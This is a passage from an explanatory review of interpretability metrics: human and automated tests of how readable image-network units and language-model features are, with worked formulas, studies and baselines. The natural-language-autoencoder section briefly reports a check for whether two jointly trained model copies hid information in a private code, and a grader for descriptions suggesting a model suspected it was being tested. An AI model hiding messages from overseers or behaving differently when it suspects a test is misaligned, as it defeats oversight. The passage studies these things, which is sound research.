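Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their design assumes features line up with individual units. If a larger network represents concepts more clearly but spreads each one over many units, a test of single units won't detect the improvement. Because people did better than chance, the researchers think that studying single units is not entirely misguided, but they accept that the result does not rule out other ways of encoding concepts.

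Colin and colleagues avoided this assumption by testing learned features. Their six models included two sizes of the same transformer, ViT-S and ViT-B, both trained on labelled images. ViT-B, whose layers are twice as wide, had a median location score of 0.86, against 0.80 for ViT-S. People's descriptions of ViT-B's features also agreed slightly more with each other, although the descriptions matched the images equally well for both models. The results hint that size can help, but they come from only one pair of models.

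The other four models were foundation models, which are trained on very large collections of captioned or unlabeled images so that people can adapt them to many tasks. Their features were less readable than those of ViT-B, although the models were more accurate on ImageNet. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between readability and performance on three tasks, and conclude that the two are largely independent. Six models are too few to support that conclusion. Every correlation for classification and segmentation (marking out the objects in an image) was negative, though even the strongest, −0.77, was not significant (p = 0.072). The results are therefore compatible with either no relationship or a substantial trade-off.

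Locality, the degree to which a feature's activation is concentrated in a small part of the image, was a better predictor. It had a correlation of 0.91 with the location score. A compact patch on a heatmap is easier to interpret than a large area, where people have to guess what the highlighted parts have in common. Zimmermann and colleagues had tested a similar idea on individual units and found no reliable relationship. Locality may therefore explain why some models have more readable features on average without predicting which units within a model are easy to read.

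### Less extreme images

A score of 80% is less impressive given that the task used only the photographs at the two ends of each unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues also gave people a harder version of the task for units from two networks, ResNet-50 and the version of it first trained on 400 million images. They kept the reference images the same but had people choose between photographs from less extreme positions in the ranking.

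| Difficulty | Position of the strongly activating photograph | Training images that activate the unit more |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | the very top | almost none |
| Medium | 99th percentile | about 13,000 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | about 64,000 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | about 190,000 |

The last column is calculated from the size of ImageNet's training set, about 1.28 million images. Even the "very hard" photographs activate the unit more strongly than 85% of all images do, so a good description of the unit should cover them.

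People's accuracy fell sharply when the task moved from the top of the ranking to the 99th percentile. With synthetic references, it fell close to chance, and the researchers did not test these references at the harder levels. With photographs, it continued to fall at the harder levels. For almost every unit, people did best at the easy level and worst at the hard one.

The size of the drop depended little on how easy a unit was at the start. Some of this must be noise. If each unit's score rests on 30 responses, a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 7 points, so some units looked easy by luck. But a high score at the extremes can also come from either a right or a wrong idea of what the unit detects. If a unit's strongest exemplars all show dogs, people who think it detects dogs will get the easy trials right even if it responds only to fur. Further down the ranking, the correct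 photograph might show a fur coat, and looking for a dog would no longer help them choose it.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder task was unfair. If a unit's activations fell into two separate groups, one very high and one moderate, the references might show one kind of behaviour and the test photographs another. They found a single group that thins out smoothly towards the top, and concluded that the easy and hard photographs probably reflect the same behaviour. But a smooth distribution does not show that similar images produced the activations, since a fur coat and a dog can produce similar values for different reasons. Either way, what people learned from the extreme examples was a poor guide to the rest of the unit's range.

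### Replacing the participant with a program

Testing whole networks with human participants is impractical. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1 alone would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data on 767 units as *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* so that others could develop an automated substitute.

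The substitute came from Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. Their Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) keeps the forced-choice task but has a program choose between the photographs. The program relies on DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two images look and that learned from human judgements of similarity. Let E⁺ be the strongly activating references, E⁻ the weakly activating ones, and s(q, E) the average similarity between a photograph q and a set of references. For each photograph the program computes

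Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻),

which is large when q looks more like the strongly activating references. If q⁺ is the correct photograph and q⁻ the wrong one, the probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 for zero. The researchers set the constant α using 5% of the units that people had judged, so that the program's scores would fall in the same range as people's. The MIS of a unit is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

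For example, suppose the correct photograph has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, so Δ(q⁺) = 0.3. If the wrong photograph has average similarities of 0.35 and 0.40, then Δ(q⁻) = −0.05. Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻) is 0.35, which is positive, so the program favours the correct photograph.

The program can also succeed by elimination. One can rewrite the difference as

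[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)].

The second bracket involves only the weakly activating references. If the wrong photograph closely resembles them, the score rises above chance even when the strong references give no information. The MIS therefore reproduces the human test, including its main weakness.

The MIS predicts human scores very well. Across individual units, its correlation with people's accuracy was 0.80. The researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor would reach only 0.82, because each human score comes from only about 30 responses. For network averages, the correlation was 0.98. To test the MIS on new units, the researchers selected the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, and recruited 236 people to judge them. People found the high-MIS units easier than randomly chosen units and the low-MIS units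 harder, and the correlation between their accuracy and the MIS was 0.85.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then scored more than 70 million units in 835 image networks. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. Network averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 had the highest. The best units were about equally readable in every network. Networks differed mainly in how many hard-to-read units they had, and some had a distinct group of units with scores only slightly above 0.5.

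More accurate networks had lower scores on average, with a correlation of about −0.5. Accuracy accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation between networks, so there are many exceptions. The researchers also scored a single network, a ResNet-50, after each of 100 passes through the training data. Its average score was above chance before training, jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, and then declined while accuracy continued to improve. The number of units never changed, so size cannot explain the decline.

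The researchers tentatively suggest that a network first learns simple detectors, for colours and basic shapes, because these bring the quickest improvement. For instance, blue in an image makes it slightly more likely that the image shows a fish. Later in training, the network replaces these with more complex detectors, which people find harder to read. The strongest exemplars of the units whose scores fell most are consistent with this explanation, but the researchers do not regard it as settled.

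Wider layers had higher scores, which gives some support to the second reason for optimism, that more units leave more room for separate concepts. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between relative width and the MIS was 0.94, but this figure comes from only five averages, which hide most of the variation between layers. Width also varies with a layer's position in the network, which separately affects the score. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel take the result as a hint that wider layers could make a network more readable, while more layers would not. Large networks often have both, so total size may be the wrong quantity to compare.

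### Changing the architecture

Cammarata reached a much more optimistic conclusion about image networks in October 2026. When he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He has since trained versions of the same size on the same data, using architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He judges 99–100% of the last-layer neurons in these versions to be easily interpretable. He attributes the lack of interpretable neurons in the original to design problems that overloaded the later layers and to weak tools that made those layers look even less interpretable than they were.

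Cammarata trained these networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. Neurons in the smaller networks were more general but, contrary to the superposition hypothesis, did not mix unrelated concepts. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had several neurons for specific kinds. A neuron for cars in general is no harder to read than one for sports cars, so a network could grow much larger without changing its legibility score.

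Cammarata and Zimmermann's group largely agree about size, since neither found that larger networks have more readable units. They disagree about architecture. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt also include changes that make deep networks easier to train, but people could not read their units any better than those of the original InceptionV1.

Both findings could still be correct. Cammarata's figure is for the last layer, while Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units from throughout each network. If the last layer supplied a tenth of the sample and accuracy on its units rose from 60% to 95%, the network's average would rise by only 3.5 points, far less than the 10 points the study was designed to detect. Late layers do seem to be less readable, since the MIS of the 835 networks tended to fall again in the last tenth of their layers. But many of those networks were modern, so newer architectures do not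 automatically prevent this drop.

The two results also use different criteria. Cammarata's percentage is the share of neurons he considers interpretable, and Zimmermann's is the share of correct answers. If people were right 80% of the time on every unit, one could say that all the units are readable, because people beat chance on each, or that none are, because people are often wrong. The choice of criterion matters a lot for InceptionV1, which had the highest average MIS of all 835 networks even though Cammarata found almost nothing readable in its last layer.

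Inspection can also reveal things that people don't need to notice in the forced-choice task. Cammarata now believes that the neuron for cat faces and car fronts responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Participants who saw both cats and cars among the references could correctly choose a new photograph of either without noticing the V. Someone inspecting the neuron at length might find the V, but might also mistakenly attribute the response to a common shape that plays no role. A blind test protects against that mistake because the participant has to make a prediction before seeing the answer.

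Cammarata calls his essay informal and presents its main claim as a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University, quoted in the same news article, considers the claim little more than a hunch. The forced-choice task and its harder versions would also work on the retrained networks, so nobody needs to rely on Cammarata's judgement of them. If accuracy on the last layer stayed high at the 95th percentile, that would be much stronger evidence than a count of neurons that look interpretable.

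### Language models of different sizes

The first large set of scores for language models suggested that larger models have less readable neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe a neuron from texts that activate it. A language model then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the score was mainly the correlation between predicted and real activations. The scores dropped steeply when the researchers applied the method to larger models, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) recount in *Automated Interpretability*. Scores also fell from earlier to later layers within a model.

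Depth could account for much of the effect of size. If each layer is harder to explain than the one before, a model with more layers will have lower average readability, even when its early layers are as readable as a small model's. OpenAI's researchers suggested this as a possible reason for the poor results on larger models.

The scores also depend on the model that writes the descriptions. More capable models wrote better descriptions, though even GPT-4 did worse than people. A large model may have neurons for subtle concepts that GPT-4 could not identify in 2023 but a person or a later model could. The falling scores show that this method worked less well on larger models, perhaps only partly because of the neurons themselves. Cammarata, who had the initial idea for the 2023 project, now considers most neurons understandable even in models with trillions of parameters, though he uses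 different tools and criteria.

As with image networks, a model's design affects how readable its units are, apart from its capability. OpenAI reported that scores improved when it trained models with a different activation function, the rule that converts a neuron's combined input into its activation. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that goes further by allowing only a limited number of neurons to be active at once. The average automated rating across 100 of its neurons was 0.866, which was 43% higher than for an ordinary model (implying a score of about 0.61 for that model). The two models had the same loss, meaning they predicted text equally well, so better prediction can't explain the difference. They may still have differed in size or number of neurons.

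Even if neurons remain equally readable as models grow, there may be more of them to read. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model needs for each token. The researchers kept the most strongly activated neurons, set the others to zero, and looked for the smallest share that would increase the model's loss by no more than 2.9%. They tested 23 models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six of these use only some of their neurons for any given token by design. The other 17 are dense models, which do not, and they come from four families:

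| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In every family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to make predictions. For Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose about twentyfold. This measures how many neurons the predictions depend on, not how easy those neurons are to describe. Explaining the largest Gemma 3 model's prediction for a single token by reading the neurons behind it would require about 286,000 descriptions.

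## How do language models rate features, and do they agree with people?

Explaining a single prediction can take 286,000 feature descriptions, too many for people to write, so researchers have language models write and test them. Studies found that these automated ratings agree fairly well with human ones. The correlation was about 0.6 to 0.7 for the main methods when people judged written descriptions, and about 0.85 when people and a capable model did the same task. But people and models can miss the same flaws. Most of the tests hardly lower the score of a description that is too broad, because they rarely include texts that fit the description but don't activate the feature.

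### Explain, simulate and score

In 2023, Bills and colleagues rated 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the steps for a single neuron:

1. Run tens of thousands of text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and find the five that activate the neuron most strongly.
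2. Give GPT-4 these excerpts, with the neuron's activation beside each token, and ask for a short description.
3. Give only the description to a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator. Ask it to predict the neuron's activation on every token of some new excerpts, as a whole number from 0 to 10.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

If aᵢ is the real activation on token i and pᵢ is the prediction, the score is

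r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²],

where ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Only the pattern matters, so a simulator that predicts half of every real activation still scores 1.

Suppose a neuron fires on the word "stop", but only after "can't" or "don't". The table shows invented activations for a six-token sentence, with predictions from a good description and from one that is too broad.

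| | We | can't | stop | at | this | stop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "'stop' after 'can't' or 'don't'" | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Predicted from "the word 'stop'" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.59 |

For the broad description, the real activations average 2 and the predictions average 3. Multiplying each token's two deviations from these averages and adding the products gives 6 + 3 + 48 + 3 + 6 − 12 = 54. The squared deviations add up to 78 and 108, so the score is 54/√(78 × 108) = 0.59. The −12 comes from the last token, where the simulator predicts 9 and the real activation is 0.

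If the sentence is instead "We can't stop here right now" and the real activations stay the same, the broad description predicts 9 on "stop" and 0 elsewhere, and its score rises to 0.99. The description is still wrong, but this sentence contains no other "stop" to reveal the error. Texts that strongly activate the neuron all contain "can't stop" or "don't stop", and few of them also contain "stop" in another context. Leo Gao found a real "don't stop" neuron during the OpenAI project. Gao and his colleagues later used an example like this to argue that simulation scores favour broad descriptions, as Zhang and Wang recount in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026).

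### Why the choice of text changes the score

Bills and colleagues scored descriptions in two ways. Random-only scoring uses five random excerpts. Top-and-random scoring adds five that strongly activate the neuron, and generally gives higher scores.

One reason is that many neurons rarely fire. If a neuron fires on one token in a thousand, independently of the others, the chance that it fires on none of the 320 tokens in five 64-token excerpts is 0.999³²⁰, or about 73%. The real activations are then zeros and small fluctuations, which the description does not cover. Adding strongly activating excerpts guarantees some large activations, and these dominate the sums in the formula. A description that predicts them can score well even if it misses all the weaker activations. The description also has an advantage on these excerpts because GPT-4 wrote it from similar ones.

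Another reason to use top-and-random scores, according to Atkinson and Feucht, is that the strongest activations show how well the method might work if researchers solved the problem of polysemanticity. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple description that covers everything it responds to.

GPT-4's descriptions of neurons scored low, averaging about 0.15 according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses OpenAI's data. OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, with a score of at least 0.8, and considered most of them not very interesting. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, but these also scored low.

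The score also depends on the simulator, which can predict activations poorly even from a good description. Atkinson and Feucht report that larger simulators did better but still predicted activations less well than people. Lee and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3.5 as the simulator, on neurons that had originally scored above 0.35. The average score for GPT-4's descriptions fell to 0.23. The weaker simulator probably explains part of the drop. Selection also explains part of it, because some of these neurons had originally scored high by chance on the texts used to test them.

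### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to process every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced tests that take less compute and use yes-or-no questions. A language model judge receives a description and five texts of about 32 tokens each.

In *detection*, the judge outputs 1 if it predicts that the feature activates anywhere in a text, and 0 if not. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge outputs 1 if it predicts that all of them fit the description, and 0 if not. One example in the instructions uses the description "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The correct output is 1 for a text with "tight end" marked, and 0 for a text with "about" and "men" marked.

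The researchers typically tested each feature on 100 activating texts, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 random texts that did not activate it. They estimated that scoring 100,000 features with the open model Llama 3.1 70B as the judge would cost $588 using detection and $676 using fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 if the simulator handled all tokens at once and $18,700 if one at a time.

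Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing scores but only 0.44 for detection scores. Fuzzing resembles simulation because both depend on identifying the right tokens, whereas detection depends on recognising the right kind of text. Two methods that need even less compute agreed less well with simulation. *Embedding* scores, which measure how similar a text and a description are in meaning, had a correlation of 0.28. *Surprisal* scores, which measure how much the description helps a language model predict the text, had a correlation of 0.15.

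Scores for individual features show what each test misses. The description "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 in fuzzing, where the judge only had to recognise whether the marked text was part of a link, but 0.19 in simulation, where the simulator had to predict which parts of the link would activate the feature. Another description, which began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 in fuzzing but 0.43 in detection, which is below chance. Such verbs appear in almost any text, so the description is little help in choosing between whole texts.

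Yes-or-no questions also don't measure how strongly a feature fires. Zhang and Wang tested this on 80 synthetic features by comparing each correct description with one that swapped the causes of high and medium activation. Detection- and fuzzing-style scores were higher for the correct description on at most 22 features, while a score based on predicted activation levels, like simulation, was higher on 67. Their own method scored the correct description higher on all 80. It asks the judge to order three texts that activate a feature weakly, moderately and strongly, which guessing would get right one time in six.

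They used this method on more than 600 SAEs and compared features by their average contribution to the SAE's total activation. The judge ordered the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contributed most, and 64.1% of the time for the others. An average over randomly chosen features therefore slightly overstates the readability of the features that contribute most.

### Finding the odd text out

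All these methods need a written description, so a feature can score poorly just because nobody found the right words for it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) avoids this problem with an intruder test adapted from earlier work on lists of words. Paulo and Belrose used features from four SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters.

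The rater sees five texts and has to pick out the intruder, which activates other features but not the one being rated. The other four activate that feature to a similar degree, because they all come from the same tenth of its activation range. The tokens that activate the feature are marked in those four texts, and about as many randomly chosen tokens are marked in the intruder. Guessing gives 20% correct.

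Across 56 features, a person was right 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time with the most strongly activating texts. With five options, the earlier correction for guessing becomes k = (p − 0.2)/0.8, so 65% correct corresponds to knowing the answer in 56% of cases. One third of the features had scores above 80%, and one in seven below 30%.

A rater might identify the intruder because its marks look random, without working out exactly what the other four texts have in common. As in the forced-choice task with photographs, a high score doesn't guarantee that anyone could describe the feature. Paulo and Belrose accept this because they count a feature as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively.

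### Agreement between people and models

People and models can answer the same kind of question in the intruder test, so their answers can be compared directly. In the earlier study of detection and fuzzing, people instead rated how well a description fitted a text and its active tokens on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers averaged these ratings for each feature and compared them with the automated scores.

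| What people did | Automated rating | Sample | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated descriptions | Fuzzing | 81 features, 700 texts | 0.69 |
| Rated descriptions | Simulation | same | 0.60 |
| Rated descriptions | Detection | same | 0.59 |
| Rated descriptions | Surprisal | same | 0.34 |
| Rated descriptions | Embedding | same | 0.32 |
| Found the intruder | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, same task | 56 features | 0.84 |
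| Found the intruder | Gemini 2.0 Flash, same task | same | 0.83 |
| Found the intruder | QwQ 32B, same task | same | 0.78 |
| Found the intruder | Llama 3.1 70B, same task | same | 0.77 |
| Found the intruder | Llama 3.1 8B, same task | same | 0.64 |

The figures for rated descriptions are rank correlations, and those for the intruder test are ordinary correlations. The rank correlation between Claude and the human rater was 0.85. For a correlation of 0.84 across 56 features, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 0.74 to 0.90, so the differences between the stronger models may be due to chance. The models are also old, so these figures may not hold for current ones.

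Paulo and Belrose compared two people's scores on 40 features and found a correlation of 0.87. Claude's scores on the same features had correlations of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. But each feature had only three to five questions. If a person's true accuracy on a feature is 65%, a score based on four questions has a standard error of about 24 percentage points. The human raters were also the researchers themselves, who know far more about language model features than most people.

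People generally scored higher than the models. Paulo and Belrose find this reassuring because it suggests that the models were not relying on patterns too obscure for people to notice. They also tried replacing the language model with a small program that compares texts by meaning, much like the automated score for image networks. Its scores correlated with human scores at only 0.48, probably because the program is not sensitive enough to which tokens are marked.

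Simulation scores match human judgments less consistently. Bills and colleagues confirmed that people tend to prefer descriptions with higher scores. Lee and colleagues then compared five ways of presenting activating text to the explainer. Five of the researchers rated the descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them, on 240 occasions for each explainer model. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the best, second-best and worst methods were the same by human rating and by simulation score.

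Human ratings and simulation scores ranked the explainers differently. When both explainers used OpenAI's original format, people rated GPT-3.5's descriptions 3.49 out of 5 on average and GPT-4's 4.37. The simulation scores for comparable neurons were 0.242 for GPT-3.5 and 0.228 for GPT-4. The samples of neurons differed, and GPT-3.5 was also the simulator, which may have helped its own descriptions. Still, a description that people rated above 4 could predict activations poorly. The raters judged it against a display of the neuron's activations and did not have to predict anything.

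### Models trained to write descriptions

GPT-4 had no special training for describing neurons, but researchers have since trained models to do it. One method samples many descriptions of each neuron and keeps the one rated highest by a fine-tuned scorer, which serves as a proxy for human judgement. The selected descriptions are then used to train a new explainer model. Researchers used this method to describe 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $0.046 each, or roughly $21,000 in total.

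They also described some of the neurons by hand. On their automated measures, the model's descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. OpenAI, by contrast, found that people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. The new descriptions may not be more accurate than the human ones, since the comparison favours the model if the measures resemble the scorer that selected its training examples.

Tests on people can guard against this. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents another trained explainer, gave three people a description and two texts. One text strongly activated the feature, and the other had a similar meaning but did not activate it at all. Each person judged 50 features and chose the right text for an average of 43.67, or 87%. After correction for guessing, this means they knew the answer about 75% of the time. The test is more demanding than one that uses random texts, because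 a description that only names the general topic gives little help when the two texts are similar.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A newer method scores a description by how well the original activation can be reconstructed from it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns a layer's activations at a single token into a paragraph of text, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. The paragraph therefore describes the layer's whole activation at that token, rather than one feature across many texts. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that the method relies on reconstruction because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so there is no right answer to check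 a description against.

If h is the real list of activations, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average over many texts, the score is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where ‖ ‖² is a squared distance. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average has an error of 0.8 and the reconstruction has an error of 0.2, the score is 0.75. Before the joint training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues teach one copy to write summaries of the preceding text and the other to reconstruct activations from them, which typically gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The finished systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

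The two copies could reach a high score by developing a private code in which, for example, the order of the sentences carries information. The researchers looked for such codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

False statements are a bigger problem. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. Such errors were common, and their rate stayed about the same during training even as the reconstruction score rose. Statements about a text's general theme were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true statement hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference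 was too noisy to use for checking individual statements. The score measures how informative the whole description is, so it is of little use for judging any particular sentence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used descriptions to change a model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the description of its activations suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, scaled the difference, and added it to the model's real activations. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The description had therefore captured something that influenced the output.

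The project also had two researchers read 186 descriptions and judge whether each one indicated that the model suspected it was being tested. An automated grader gave the same answer as the researchers for 97% of them. This shows that the grader could interpret the descriptions, but the comparison did not test whether they were true.

### Descriptions that fit only some of the texts

An explainer can only describe the texts it receives, and researchers usually provide the ones that activate a feature most strongly. The study that introduced detection and fuzzing includes a feature whose strongest examples all concern buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. A description based on these examples scored 0.80 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection. When the explainer received examples from the feature's whole range of activation strengths, its description also covered "buff" and the television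 character Buffy, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93.

Drawing examples from a feature's whole activation range, instead of only the strongest ones, can also hide the pattern. For a feature related to food and leftovers, the strongest examples led to a clear description that scored 0.89 in both fuzzing and detection. Examples from the whole range led to a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 in fuzzing and 0.54 in detection. On average, though, the wider sample gave higher scores. Testing the descriptions only on strongly activating text would miss this advantage.

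Paulo and Belrose used a variant of the intruder test to show that weak and strong activations often come from different kinds of text. Llama 3.1 70B saw five texts that all activated a feature and had to pick out the intruder, which activated it to a different degree. When the intruder came from the weakest tenth of activations and the other texts from the strongest tenth, the model found it 51% of the time. If most features only detected whether one concept was present, its accuracy should have stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing.

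The dataset can mislead in the same way. A unit might respond to any two numbers joined by punctuation. In a collection of sports news, its strongest examples would all be match results, and the label "match results" would also score well on new articles from that collection. In a collection of religious texts, the same unit would appear to detect verse numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) described this kind of error in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, where a neuron in the language model BERT could appear to encode one simple concept on a given dataset when it encoded something more complex. They recommended testing such claims on several datasets.

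Whether an SAE feature fires can depend on the dataset. In one SAE with 131,000 features, 15% of the features in a typical layer never fired on 10 million tokens from one dataset of web text. On a dataset closer to the language model's training data, only about 1% never fired. Among features that fired often enough to score, the median detection score was nearly the same on both datasets, at 0.74 and 0.76. This suggests features are about equally easy to describe on either dataset, but a feature that scores high on both could still have a different description on each.

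### Scores that fail simple checks

Even with well-chosen texts, the scoring formula can favour the wrong description. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the dogs and the cat, so the correct description is "pet". *Recall* is the share of activating pictures that match the description, and *precision* is the share of matching pictures that activate the neuron. *Intersection over union* is the number of pictures that match the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

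| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a feature activates on pets, the descriptions "pet" and "animal" have the same recall because both fit every example that activates it, while "pet" and "dog" have the same precision because the feature activates on everything either one describes. Someone who looks only at the most strongly activating examples and asks whether a description fits them is measuring recall.

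Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks. They started with the correct labels for a neuron, which state whether each input contains the concept. They then either removed half of them at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow, or added an equal number of false ones, to imitate one that is too broad. A metric passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both checks. Five of 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, F1 (which combines precision and recall), and the area under the precision-recall curve. Passing is only a minimum requirement for a reliable metric.

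Adding false labels should lower a metric's score. Correlation passed this test on a random sample of inputs but failed it with top-and-random sampling, which Bills and colleagues used. The score fell for 99.9% of neurons with random sampling, but for only 60% with top-and-random sampling. Random sampling also worked better for separating correct from incorrect descriptions of neurons whose function was known. Correlation scored 0.88 on this task with random sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling, where 1 is perfect.

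This helps explain an earlier result. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* took 300 of the descriptions that GPT-4 had scored highest and tested them on new sentences. Their average F1 was only 0.56. Among these descriptions, those with higher GPT-4 scores did not have higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1), but the scores covered too narrow a range for this comparison to be very informative.

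Detection and fuzzing have a similar weakness. When they use equal numbers of activating texts and random non-activating ones, they can score an overly broad description almost as high as the correct one. Suppose a feature fires on one text in 1,000, and a description matches all of those texts plus an equal number of others. Only half of the matching texts activate the feature, so the description's precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. But it is wrong about only one in 999 non-activating texts, so a judge who applied it perfectly would be right on 100% of the activating texts and 99.9% of the others, for an expected accuracy of 99.95%.

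The researchers who introduced these tests recognised the problem and proposed replacing the random texts with texts that activate similar features. For the "can't stop" neuron, such a test would include sentences that use "stop" in other contexts. A judge using the description "the word 'stop'" would get those sentences wrong.

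## How readable are random directions and untrained networks?

A feature can get a high legibility score even when the network has learned nothing. In language models, features learned from untrained networks often score almost as high as those learned from trained ones, because patterns in the text, such as repeated words, survive in a network with random weights. Random directions in a trained layer usually score lower than learned features, but the gap varies between layers. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without a *null baseline*, which is the score the same procedure gives to something with no learned meaning.

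### What a baseline adds to a score

Suppose an SAE's features have an average detection score of 0.80 on a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts. Guessing would score 0.50, so the earlier correction gives (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60, and the features seem more than halfway from chance to perfect. Now suppose the same kind of SAE is trained on the same network before the network has had any training, and its features average 0.75. With 0.75 as the baseline, the corrected score is only (0.80 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 0.20. The untrained network's features already beat chance by 0.25, compared with 0.30 for the trained network's features.

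The remaining gap of 0.05 is also uncertain. If individual features' scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 and each average covers 100 features, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.02, so the true gap could be from about 0.01 to 0.09.

Descriptions can be correct even when the baseline is high. If a feature of an untrained network fires only on the word "trainers", then "the word 'trainers'" is a correct description and should get a high score. A high score is therefore poor evidence that training produced a feature. Two networks can also have the same average score while their features respond to very different things.

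The neurons of the language model in *Sparse Transformer* scored 0.866, but the size of their lead depends heavily on the baseline. Guessing would score 0.50, a small dense model scored 0.565, and a dense model that predicts text equally well scored 0.605. A dense model with the same number of neurons scored 0.667, so the number of neurons explains only a small part of the sparse model's lead. Because the dense models were also trained, these comparisons measure the effect of sparsity, and an untrained model would be needed to measure the effect of training.

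Different null baselines rule out different explanations of a high score:

| Baseline | What stays the same | What an equally high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction in a trained layer | The network and the texts | Most directions in the layer are about as readable |
| Rotated axes | All the information in the layer | The network's own units are not special |
| Shuffled descriptions | The features and the texts | The judge can answer without the right description |
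| SAE with random weights | The network and its activations | A large dictionary with sparse activations is enough |
| Untrained network | The architecture, the texts and the SAE training | Structure in the text or the architecture is enough |

Shuffling means testing each feature with another feature's description. This exposes clues in the test that help a judge answer correctly without relying on the description. In fuzzing, for example, a feature might mark only nouns, while the incorrect markings fall on words of every kind. A judge could then prefer the more consistent markings regardless of the description.

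### Random directions in image networks

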